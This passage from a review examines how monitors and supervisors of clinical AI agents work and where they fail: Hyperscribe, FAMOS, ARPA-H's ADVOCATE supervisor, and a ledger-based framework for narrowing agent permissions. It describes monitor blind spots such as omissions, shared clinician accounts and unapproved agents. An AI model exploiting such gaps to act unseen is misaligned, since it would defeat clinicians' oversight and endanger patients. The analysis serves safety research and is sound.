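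The agent processes the conversation in short segments. It transcribes the speech, labels the speakers, picks out instructions such as "start this drug", and fills in details such as the drug's standard code. It then produces a command, which is a predefined action such as adding a diagnosis or creating a medication order. The agent can take only the actions on the list of commands, which rules out many kinds of harm without any need for an alarm.

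However, a valid command can contain false information. One clinician reported that the agent had recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. The entry was correctly formatted, and a person noticed the mistake. Engineers traced it to the step that turns the transcript into instructions. They rewrote the prompt for that step and switched to a transcription service that recognised speakers better, and reports of such mix-ups fell to two.

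The parts of this monitoring work at different times:

| Part | When it works |
|---|---|
| Limits on commands and checks of their format | live, during the consultation |
| Measurement of delays and technical failures | live |
| Logs of prompts, responses and settings | recorded live, read later |
| Comments from clinicians | written during or after the consultation, analysed later |
| Scoring of notes on 823 test cases | before the release of a new version |

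Hyperscribe's live monitoring checks whether the software is working and whether a command has the right form. No live monitor checks whether an entry is clinically correct, so in practice the clinician has to do that.

The live system took a median of 8.1 seconds to process a segment of audio. In the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to write a note ran into an error, usually output in the wrong format. After automatic retries, 99.6% of attempts produced a note. Neither this figure nor the live checks measure whether the notes were correct.

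#### What the feedback shows

Clinicians sent 107 comments between September and December 2025. Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their process for finding and fixing problems works.

These percentages are weak evidence of improvement because they describe the mix of comments, not how often the agent was wrong. If clinicians stopped reporting a familiar problem, the share of errors would fall even if the agent had not improved. The numbers are also small. The September percentages could come from as few as 14 comments, with 11 reporting errors and two positive, and the December percentages from as few as 20. The comments came from early users, who may be more enthusiastic than others.

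The comments were still useful for finding specific faults. The most common complaint, in 42 of the 107, was that the agent had failed to produce a proper entry, for example because the treatment plan was too short. Shah and colleagues' categories for investigating comments include complex technical problems, such as one patient's data appearing in another's record for unclear reasons. A simple program that compares patient identifiers might catch such a mix-up before it reaches the record.

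#### Testing each new version

The pre-release tests are the most developed part of the system. Twenty clinicians spent a total of 919 hours writing scoring criteria for 823 cases, most of them from real consultations. A language model scored the notes each new version produced against these criteria. The median score rose from 84% to about 95% over seven versions. Nearly all the gain came when the developers switched to newer language models. Their earlier changes to the prompts and data format had made almost no difference.

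The median score was 95%, but a quarter of the notes scored 81% or less, so serious errors are still possible. The clinicians also found treatment plans, including medication changes, among the hardest things to turn into criteria, so the test may be weakest on these plans, where a mistake would matter most.

Once the criteria exist, testing a version costs about $3,600. That makes it realistic to repeat the tests whenever a vendor changes the model, although each kind of agent would need its own test cases.

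### FAMOS: monitoring radiology AI across hospitals

Hospitals have used AI to read medical images for longer than they have used agents, so the monitoring of that AI is more mature. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for two commercial products that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. They installed it at two NHS trusts (groups of publicly funded British hospitals), each of which processed its own images and shared only summary data. They simulated deployment by running 1,462 past X-rays through the system.

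FAMOS doesn't need to know the correct diagnosis. It watches for changes in three places.

A model converts each X-ray into an embedding, and FAMOS flags the image if its embedding is further from the average than a set threshold. At one trust, FAMOS flagged 78 of 898 images, and most of those 78 had a real quality problem, such as a badly positioned patient. The proportion flagged means little, because the threshold is calculated from the same images in a way that flags slightly less than a tenth of any collection.

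FAMOS monitors how often the AI reports a given finding, using a form of CUSUM that adjusts for each patient's age and sex. For example, if the expected chance of a report is 10%, doubling the odds would raise it to about 18%. A report therefore adds ln(0.18/0.10) ≈ 0.6 to a running total, and the absence of one subtracts about 0.1. FAMOS raises an alarm if the total gets high enough. It uses a similar total to detect whether the odds have halved.

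Most findings were stable, but four produced alarms. Some of the alarms may be false, because FAMOS ran separate charts for every finding, product and direction of change. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 20 charts would produce one false alarm on average. Neither vendor updated its model during the study.

At each trust, four professionals qualified to report on X-rays accepted or rejected the AI's results in ten sessions over three months. At one trust, they accepted about 72% throughout. At the other, the fitted acceptance rate rose from about 70% to 83%. Readers at the second trust may have become too trusting or may have learned correctly that the AI was reliable, but FAMOS can't distinguish these explanations without the true diagnoses. No individual reader's change was large enough to set off an alarm.

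This last measure would be valuable for agents, since many of them depend on human approval. If clinicians accept more of the renewal agent's drafts each month, the clinic should find out whether the drafts have improved or the clinicians have stopped reading them. The clinic could test this by planting a few faulty drafts, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its experiment with paid testers.

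FAMOS kept its raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers collected the data from one trust too late. They could report on the images and the AI's findings only for the other trust.

#### Why watching a predictor is different

An X-ray program takes one image, reports findings from a fixed list, and stops. Its report on one patient doesn't affect the next image, so a monitor can look for a shift across hundreds of reports. Each action an agent takes can change the record it reads next, and a single run can do harm before anyone has enough data to see a trend.

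If the renewal agent sends one dangerous order in two thousand, its averages barely change, so FAMOS's methods would probably miss the order. They also cannot hold it. They could detect a problem that affects many runs. For example, if the laboratory changed its code for potassium, the share of renewals without a recent result would rise, and a CUSUM chart could show this within days. A clinic would need both checks on individual orders and monitoring across many runs.

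### ADVOCATE: building the agent and its supervisor together

The most ambitious project is the *ADVOCATE* programme from ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research. The programme aims to produce agents that can adjust medicines, appointments, diet and exercise for patients with heart disease, and a supervisory AI that monitors the agents once they are in use. ARPA-H announced the awards in September 2026 and has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the four-year, $62.7 million programme.

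The programme starts with heart failure, which poses much the same problem as the lisinopril renewal. Clinicians introduce four classes of medicine and raise the doses over months, checking kidney function, other laboratory values and blood pressure at each step (Hodson, 2026, *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*). One wrong adjustment can put a patient in hospital with high potassium or kidney injury.

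Three companies are building agents that deal directly with patients:

- Atman Health uses a language model to talk to patients and read records, but leaves clinical decisions to a conventional program with more than 9,000 explicit criteria.
- Updoc has clinicians write rules, and software checks every action the agent proposes against approved protocols before it goes ahead.
- Tempus AI is extending its existing patient app, Olivia, to monitor patients continuously and run a deeper analysis when their health changes.

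Atman's and Updoc's designs already have rules between the language model and the patient. The supervisor would add another layer and is meant to work for other diseases too.

#### Stanford's supervisor

Stanford University is building the supervisor to detect unsafe recommendations in real time. It has three stages, each using more computing power than the last. An outlier filter looks for unusual behaviour, a rule-based screen checks for known problems, and an auditing agent researches the remaining questions and gives reasons for its judgement of each claim. ARPA-H's announcement does not specify whether the supervisor could also block unsafe recommendations.

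If each stage passes on only what it flags, and each catches 90% of the harmful recommendations it receives, the three stages together catch only 73% (0.9³). Using the outlier filter to decide which cases go further would be particularly risky, because if an agent habitually raises doses too quickly, those increases would not be outliers. Running the rules on every recommendation would reduce this risk and require little computation.

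#### Evaluation and timetable

ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to evaluate the systems independently. DCRI, Duke University's clinical research institute, leads a group of health systems that will assess the agents and their supervisors.

Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, plans to test agents on existing records and then use them in care under cardiologists' oversight. A pilot and a randomised trial with about 2,500 patients will follow. An agent will help half of the patients and their physicians, and the other half will receive routine care.

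The developers of the patient-facing agents must apply to the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, for authorisation within 24 months of their awards, by around September 2028. Atman plans to seek permission for a clinical study after 12 months. Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reported that ARPA-H would drop some of the teams after about a year.

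Kaiser's trial compares such agents with routine care. It could provide the first strong evidence on whether the agents help patients, but it is not designed to show whether the supervisor does. The trial is also too small to measure how well a supervisor catches rare errors. If an agent made a dangerous error for one patient in 1,000, there would be about one such error among the roughly 1,250 patients in the agent group. To test the supervisor, the evaluators would have to plant errors or compare supervised agents with unsupervised ones in simulation.

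ADVOCATE had published no results by early December 2026, three months after the awards. The programme is evidence that a government agency considers a separate supervisor worth funding, but it does not yet show that such a supervisor works.

### How far the main systems have come

| System | What it watches | Live or afterwards | Tested on | Effect on patients measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | whether a user may see the data | after the search, before the answer | 316 questions about intensive-care data | no |
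| Deferral method of Zhang and colleagues | agreement among five diagnoses | before anyone acts on the diagnosis | simulated consultations based on 551 hospital cases and 990 case reports | no |
| ClinGuard | each proposed action | designed to check before the action | examples from past hospital records | no; pilot proposed |
| Hyperscribe | form of commands, technical faults, quality of notes | form and faults live; quality before release and through later feedback | 823 test cases and 107 comments from live use | no |
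| FAMOS | X-rays, AI findings, readers' agreement | designed to follow trends live | 1,462 past X-rays at two NHS trusts | no |
| Stanford's supervisor in ADVOCATE | recommendations of heart-failure agents | intended to run live | no published test | no; Kaiser's trial will measure the effect of the agents |

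## Why is monitoring hard to fit to clinical care?

Harm in clinical care can result from a series of acceptable actions, and it may not appear until weeks after the agent has finished. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients on warfarin need regular blood tests for INR, a measure of how slowly their blood clots. A clot may form if the INR is too low, and the patient may bleed if it is too high.

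An agent handles a patient's follow-up under a clinician-approved protocol. The patient's results have been stable, but the next test is due while the patient is travelling.

| The agent's action | Why it looks acceptable | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the test to a later date | The protocol allows a short delay | The last INR gets older |
| Continues the current dose | A clinician authorised the dose | The dose now depends on an old result |
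| Reports that the last INR was in range | The statement is true | The patient may see less need for a test |
| Closes the outreach task | The agent has rescheduled the test | The only reminder may disappear |

Closing the task is dangerous if it removes the only reminder and no clinician has taken responsibility for the new test, because the clinic then has no way to make sure the patient gets it. If the patient then starts an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, the INR could rise for weeks without anyone knowing.

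### Why most monitors would miss it

A rule checker would probably raise no alert, because the protocol permits every action. A drift monitor such as RGE would also find little to flag, since the agent keeps to its role, serves the original goal and cites a real result. Even a review that evening would show only a rescheduled test and a completed task, because any harm would come later.

The missed test is an omission, so it leaves no tool call for a monitor to inspect. Most of the monitors described so far run when the agent acts, but this agent does nothing more for the patient after closing the task. Detecting the missed test requires a timer that keeps running after the task closes. ProbGuard's countdown could do this if the clinic didn't stop it when the agent's run ended.

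Counting the agent's actions wouldn't help much either. Liu and Liu point out that a few actions can have lasting effects, because a single summary in the record may influence every clinician or agent who reads it later.

The risk also depends on the patient. The same four actions might be harmless for someone with no other illness and dangerous for someone who has just changed medicines. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) makes a similar point about sudden kidney injury, where the right decision depends on trends, competing priorities and the care setting. For example, a potassium result of 5.4 is less alarming in a patient who has had 5.3 for years than in one who had 4.1 last week. A monitor that reads only the agent's latest call can't distinguish these patients.

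These obstacles follow from how clinical care works, but the warfarin case is an illustration, and Liu and Liu do not estimate how often agents cause such failures. A completed task is weak evidence of safety. In a benchmark that Liu and Liu cite, patient-facing agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks, but their scores for triage quality (how well they judged how urgently a patient needs care) ranged from 32% to 88%.

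### Recovery margin

Liu and Liu propose judging an agent by whether the people and software around it could still correct the patient's care. They call this recoverability and distinguish it from reversibility, which is about whether someone can undo a particular action. Closing a task is reversible because anyone can reopen it, but if nobody notices that it needs reopening, the chance to prevent a bleed may pass. A patient can't undo taking a tablet, but clinic staff can often still manage its effects if they are watching for them.

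The recovery margin is the remaining opportunity to correct the patient's care. It has at least three components:

- *Biological reserve* is whether the patient's body still allows an effective correction. In the warfarin case, the signs include the latest INR, its trend, any bleeding and any new illness.
- *Operational reserve* is whether the clinic can act in time. This depends on how long it takes to reach the patient, get a test result and find someone to review it.
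- *Epistemic reserve* is whether anyone has enough reliable information to see the problem. An old INR or an incomplete list of medicines reduces it.

Liu and Liu argue against combining these components into a single score, because a strong value for one shouldn't offset a dangerous value for another. A clinic that can reach the patient within an hour still has a problem if it doesn't know the current INR. They also warn against treating missing data as reassuring.

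Operational reserve could trigger an intervention, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose a clinician has set day 14 as the latest acceptable date for the test. The clinic needs two days to reach the patient, three to arrange the test and one to review the result, six in total. If nobody has confirmed an appointment by day 8, the system restricts the agent. For a patient who lives far from a laboratory and needs two more days, the cutoff is day 6.

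A single deadline for all patients would therefore protect some of them less. But adjusting the deadline would mean that patients with poor access to care lose the agent's help sooner, although they may have the fewest alternatives. Liu and Liu acknowledge that restricting an agent can itself cause harm where no clinician is available to take over.

### A ledger of open obligations

To catch omissions, Liu and Liu propose a ledger that records what someone still has to do for each patient. Each entry has a required action, a deadline and an accountable owner. For the warfarin patient, it might look like this:

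| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Required action | Measure the INR and review the result |
| Deadline | Day 14 |
| Owner | A named clinician in the anticoagulation service |
| Test location | A laboratory near where the patient is staying |
| Fallback | A second way to contact the patient |
| Evidence needed to close | A result that matches this patient and this test, a documented review, and an owner for any follow-up |

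The agent can close its outreach task without closing this entry. The entry stays open until someone verifies that the work is done or an authorised person cancels it and records a clinical reason. Passing the work to another team changes the owner only when that team accepts it. The entry also remains when the model or agent is replaced, so the record of unfinished work isn't lost.

A supervisory service separate from the agent checks the ledger against laboratory data, the patient record and message acknowledgements. Ordinary rules can detect a missed deadline, a missing owner or a failed attempt to contact the patient. The agent can't change the rules, its own permissions or the evidence needed to close an entry.

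#### How permissions narrow

The agent's authority has four levels: it may act on its own, act within tighter limits, only make recommendations, or leave all actions to people. In the warfarin case, if day 8 arrives without a confirmed test:

1. The supervisory service blocks the agent from postponing the test again or changing the dose. The agent may still contact the patient, track the test and make recommendations. The patient does not stop taking warfarin.
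2. The service sends the anticoagulation clinic the last INR, the current dose, the agent's earlier actions and the open obligation.
3. If nobody accepts the case within a set time, the service alerts a backup team.
4. A clinician reviews what has happened and accepts responsibility. Acknowledging the alert is not enough.
5. The agent regains its authority only if a clinician renews it, for a stated purpose and period.

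Here an agent with a perfect record can lose authority because the patient's situation has changed, whereas AGENTCAP reduces permissions because of the agent's own behaviour and restores them automatically after enough normal outcomes.

Liu and Liu say that nobody has validated the framework and that its benefits are still hypotheses. They propose testing separately whether a low recovery margin predicts failures better than the severity of the patient's illness does, and whether the framework reduces failures compared with existing safeguards without creating too much work. They also suggest interrupting agents at random and measuring how well a clinician can take over. Some clinicians would get only the patient record, while others would also get the agent's raw history or a structured summary.

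The ledger can track only the obligations entered in it, a weakness that such tests should examine. A rescheduled laboratory test is easy to record because it has a code and a date, but a sentence in a clinic note, such as "recheck if she feels dizzy", is harder. A language model might extract the sentence, but if it doesn't, the ledger will have no deadline for the supervisory service to check.

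### Too few examples of harm

Training or calibrating a monitor requires reliably labelled runs, including harmful ones. These are probably scarce in clinical care, although the evidence is indirect. In the warfarin case, harm may appear weeks later, perhaps at another hospital, and some patients bleed even when monitored perfectly, so someone has to judge whether the agent contributed. Labelling a run harmless also takes time, because a run that looks successful today may not look so in a month.

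Clinicians spent hundreds of hours writing Hyperscribe's scoring criteria, which gives an idea of how much work labelling can take. Labels from one hospital may also be of limited use at another. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, list weaker performance in new populations and institutions among the familiar problems of medical AI. A hospital may therefore have to label some of its own runs before it can trust a monitor's threshold.

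Benchmarks could supply some of the missing examples. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents on 100 long tasks in a simulated electronic record, based on real consultations between physicians. Physicians wrote and reviewed the tasks, which have 670 checkpoints in total. With 12 agents and three attempts per task, the benchmark produced about 3,600 runs, of which more than 1,900 failed. Those runs would give developers of a monitor a useful start, but someone would still have to separate dangerous orders from failures such as incomplete notes, because an error that fails a checkpoint would not necessarily harm a patient.

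### Privacy limits on what a monitor can keep

The most informative record of an agent's run may contain a patient's diagnoses, test results and private messages, and a monitor that stores it creates another copy to protect. FAMOS kept raw data for only 30 days, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its researchers from checking risk ratings against the underlying data. Liu and Liu's framework, by contrast, needs a record that lasts as long as the patient's open obligations and survives software changes.

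One compromise is to leave the data where they are. Liu and Liu point to the Sentinel System, in which the FDA runs safety analyses across many organisations while each keeps control of its own data. This approach could reveal that agents at several hospitals were leaving tests overdue, but it would be less helpful to an engineer who needs to read a particular run to find out why.

A recording tool can leak patient information. In September 2024, an AI note-taker joined an Ontario hospital's online meeting about patients with liver disease. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it entered through the calendar of a physician who had left 15 months earlier but was still on the recurring invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there. The invitation and the account were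 both valid, so a monitor that checked only whether the login was genuine would not have flagged the note-taker.

### Agents that use clinicians' accounts

To monitor an agent, a hospital has to know which actions are the agent's. The best available figures on this come from a survey of 250 US healthcare leaders by the research firm Vanson Bourne. Imprivata, which sells software for managing logins and access, commissioned the survey. Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Health care's emerging risk* that 28% of the organisations already had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them.

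Brinsa reports that 35% of the surveyed organisations run agents in clinical work under delegated clinical identity, meaning that an agent acts with a clinician's access rights. Another 46% combine this with service accounts, which belong to software, and only 16% rely on service accounts alone. In total, 81% of the organisations run agents that use clinicians' identities.

Sharing an account with a doctor can hide changes in an agent's behaviour. Suppose the doctor opens 40 charts a day and the agent opens ten. If the agent starts opening 20, its activity doubles, but the account's total rises by only 20%, from 50 to 60. An anomaly detector might not distinguish that rise from a busy day. A trust score would also mix the doctor's record with the agent's, and suspending the account to stop the agent would lock out the doctor.

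The 81% doesn't show how many hospitals have this problem, because the survey figures that Brinsa reports don't distinguish simple account sharing from delegated-access systems that record both the person and the software acting for that person. Such systems would let a monitor tell the person from the software.

Monitoring may also miss some agents entirely. In the same survey, 72% of respondents said their organisation at least occasionally deploys AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. Brinsa rightly cautions that this doesn't mean 72% of deployments are unapproved, or that every unapproved tool is an agent. Imprivata has a product to sell, and its description of the method omits how it recruited respondents and how many declined.

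Even so, 86% of respondents felt at least fairly sure that they could control what their agents do. But only 17% thought existing identity systems were adequate without changes. According to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026), 48% thought their current approach was mostly sufficient but needed adapting, 20% wanted dedicated identities for agents within existing systems, and 12% wanted a new class of identity with its own controls.

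The technical remedy is fairly clear. Guidance from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry body, calls for every agent to have a unique identity, defined boundaries and a record of normal behaviour (summarised in Imprivata, 2026). Permissions should also expire. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) warns of duplicated agents, unclear accountability and tool permissions that outlast their original purpose. Short-lived tokens like AGENTCAP's would keep permissions from lingering, but they would not reveal an agent that a department had installed without the hospital's approval.

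### Adding alarms to a busy ward

Clinicians already receive alerts from other software, and a monitor adds more. Thongprayoon and colleagues argue that alerts with fixed thresholds often miss the clinical context and contribute to alert fatigue, in which people stop responding because too many alerts are unhelpful. Their argument does not include a measured rate of alarms or false alarms.

Most evidence about agents in particular comes from what staff expect. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany. The participants expected less routine paperwork and better coordination, but more checking, supervision and handling of exceptions. They also expected to remain responsible for actions they had delegated. They had volunteered for the study and were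 partly describing a future technology, so the interviews identify likely problems but can't show how large they are.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) gives an account closer to daily practice, describing nurses who have to work with untested AI tools without guidance about who is responsible for errors. It opens with a fictional nurse, based on the experiences of real ones, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in a 12-hour shift. An alert about one patient interrupts her while she is checking on another, and later she looks for errors in AI-written summaries and orders. The composite can't establish how common such shifts are, but it shows how the work of supervising an agent may fall to nurses who are also caring for patients.

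The time needed to review escalated cases limits how many patients an agent can look after. Suppose a nurse has two hours a day for these cases and each takes ten minutes, so the nurse can review 12. If the monitor escalates 3% of patients on a given day, the agent can safely manage at most 400 patients, however many its software could serve. With 800 patients, half the escalated cases would go unreviewed, even if every alarm were correct.

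Liu and Liu recommend that a hospital in this position give the agent less to do or hire more supervisors rather than raise the alarm threshold, because silencing safety-critical alarms hides the shortage without fixing it. They also suggest concentrating human review on consequential decisions, such as postponing a test for a second time. This fits the evidence from Anthropic's testers, who became less careful as the approval requests accumulated.

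### Few agents do more than administration

A clinical monitor is also hard to test because there are few clinical agents to test it on. Liu and Liu describe real-world use as early and say most agents do administrative work. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) observes that companies market systems as independent agents when in practice those systems work within tight limits and depend on human oversight.

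*Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) seems to suggest otherwise, reporting survey results in which agents are involved in 33% of clinical workflows. But if only 28% of organisations have agents in production, the 33% figure must either include pilots or leave out organisations without agents. It is also an estimate by people who manage security and AI strategy, and "involved in" could mean anything from booking a room to changing a dose.

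Agents' current abilities are one reason for caution. The best agent on *PhysicianBench* completed 46% of the tasks. The benchmark's leaderboard, which Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues maintain, gives more detail for the top two models:

| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts | Tasks solved in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28.0% |
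| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 18.0% |

GPT-5.5 thus solved 28% of the tasks every time, failed about 43% every time, and was inconsistent on the other 29%. Repeating the run, as in the deferral method of Zhang and colleagues, might expose many of the inconsistent cases. It would help less with the tasks the agent always failed if it made the same mistake each time. These scores date from the first half of 2026, and companies have released stronger models since, so the best current agents would probably do better.

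Liu and Liu cite a more encouraging result from a randomised, blinded study of AMIE, a conversational medical system that managed simulated patients over several visits. Its reasoning about their care was not inferior to that of primary care physicians. That study tested decisions about care, whereas *PhysicianBench* tests whether an agent can carry out a long series of steps in a patient record. An agent may need both abilities, and a monitor has to watch for failures of either.

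The benchmarks also leave out much of the work where a failure like the warfarin one could happen. *PhysicianBench* doesn't yet cover medication management in hospital or discharge summaries. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which tests agents that talk to both doctor and patient while using the record, excludes specialist referrals and follow-up after discharge. Better scores on these benchmarks would therefore be little help in judging whether an agent leaves a medical test with no one responsible for it.

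Hospitals have good reason to keep agents under close review until monitors are proven, but that review makes monitors harder to prove because clinicians catch the errors first. Liu and Liu acknowledge that their framework may add little to short tasks that end with a clinician's check. Hospitals could at least measure a monitor's false alarms by running it silently alongside such agents before anyone relies on it.

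### What the law requires after a product is on the market

US and EU rules require some monitoring of products in use, but they don't require a separate monitor that checks each of an agent's actions before it happens.

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their medical devices may have caused. In 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, including how to manage risk over a product's life, monitor it after release and control changes to it. FDA guidance of this kind doesn't bind companies, and Liu and Liu still cited it as a draft in November 2026. US law also generally doesn't treat purely administrative software as a medical device. Closing an outreach task, the step that caused the trouble in the warfarin example, looks administrative, so software that does it may not count as a medical device.

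The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Providers of such systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime and report serious incidents. The systems must log events automatically and allow human overseers to interrupt them. Hospitals that use them must monitor their operation and keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties are not yet in force for medical devices. The act as adopted applies them from August 2027, and the European Commission has proposed a later date.

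Human oversight comes closest to a duty of live monitoring, but the act doesn't specify how a hospital should provide it. A clinician with a stop button and good logs might satisfy the requirement and still miss the overdue test. Liu and Liu make the related criticism that both sets of rules mainly address whether a product remains safe over its lifecycle. The warfarin case depends on whether it is still safe to let the agent act for this patient, and it may become unsafe even if the software is unchanged and performing normally on average.

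Pre-release evidence doesn't fill the gap. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* notes that many AI-enabled devices reach the market through routes that don't require a prospective clinical evaluation, and that recalls are concentrated among products without clinical validation. *From Prediction to Agency* (2026) adds that validating a prediction doesn't validate the actions that follow from it. A company might show that its software accurately predicts high potassium without showing that the agent orders the right test for the right patient at the right time.

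Liu and Liu want regulators to consider making continued use of an agent conditional on a "trajectory safety case". In this document, a hospital would state what the agent may do, when it loses authority, who takes over and what evidence supports these arrangements. The hospital would have to be responsible for the document, because the developer can't know how long it takes to reach a patient or whether a specialist is available at night. Writing and maintaining it could be a substantial burden for a small clinic.

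### The case for allowing more autonomy

Medicine already trusts implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) to monitor a patient's heartbeat continuously and treat dangerous rhythms without human approval. Modi (2026), in *Beyond Terminator Narratives*, argues that doctors accepted these devices because they work within explicit limits, even though their detection of dangerous rhythms remained uncertain. Clinicians program the ranges that trigger treatment, the treatments come in tiers, a clinician can override the device, and the device keeps a record of what it did. Manufacturers, clinicians and health systems each have defined responsibilities.

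Much of this carries over. A hospital can limit an agent to certain orders, match the intervention to the danger, let a clinician overrule it and keep a record that people can inspect. The history of the ICD also shows that a monitor that sometimes makes mistakes can still be worth using if the alternative is worse, as waiting for a doctor usually is for a patient with a lethal heart rhythm.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. An ICD interprets electrical signals from one organ and chooses from a short list of treatments, while an agent reads free text and may combine many tools in ways nobody listed in advance. A cardiologist can also use the ICD's record to check whether the rhythm justified the treatment, but it may take weeks to learn whether the warfarin agent's decision was harmful. Modi himself notes that many clinical AI systems are put into use after retrospective studies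 and staged evaluations, without randomised trials showing that they improve outcomes.

An ICD resembles the supervisor more than the agent. It monitors a few signals from a complicated system that it doesn't control, and intervenes when they cross programmed limits. Liu and Liu's supervisory service does much the same with deadlines, owners and test results. The analogy therefore supports a simple monitor with the power to intervene better than it supports a language-model agent that prescribes on its own judgement.

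Many of the checks a monitor makes apply across diseases. A missing owner, a result from the wrong patient, an expired permission or an unanswered message is a problem in cancer care as much as in heart failure. One program could check for all of these, which gives some support to ADVOCATE's aim of a supervisor that works across diseases.

The limits would still need tailoring. An overdue INR and an overdue cholesterol test can look the same in a ledger but differ in urgency, and the clinic's response times affect both. TrustBench's weaker results outside the intended domain are some evidence that tailoring matters. A supervisor could share most of its software across diseases while clinicians in each specialty set the deadlines, the thresholds and the evidence needed to close a case. This would reduce the work of tailoring, but each new set of limits would need its own test.
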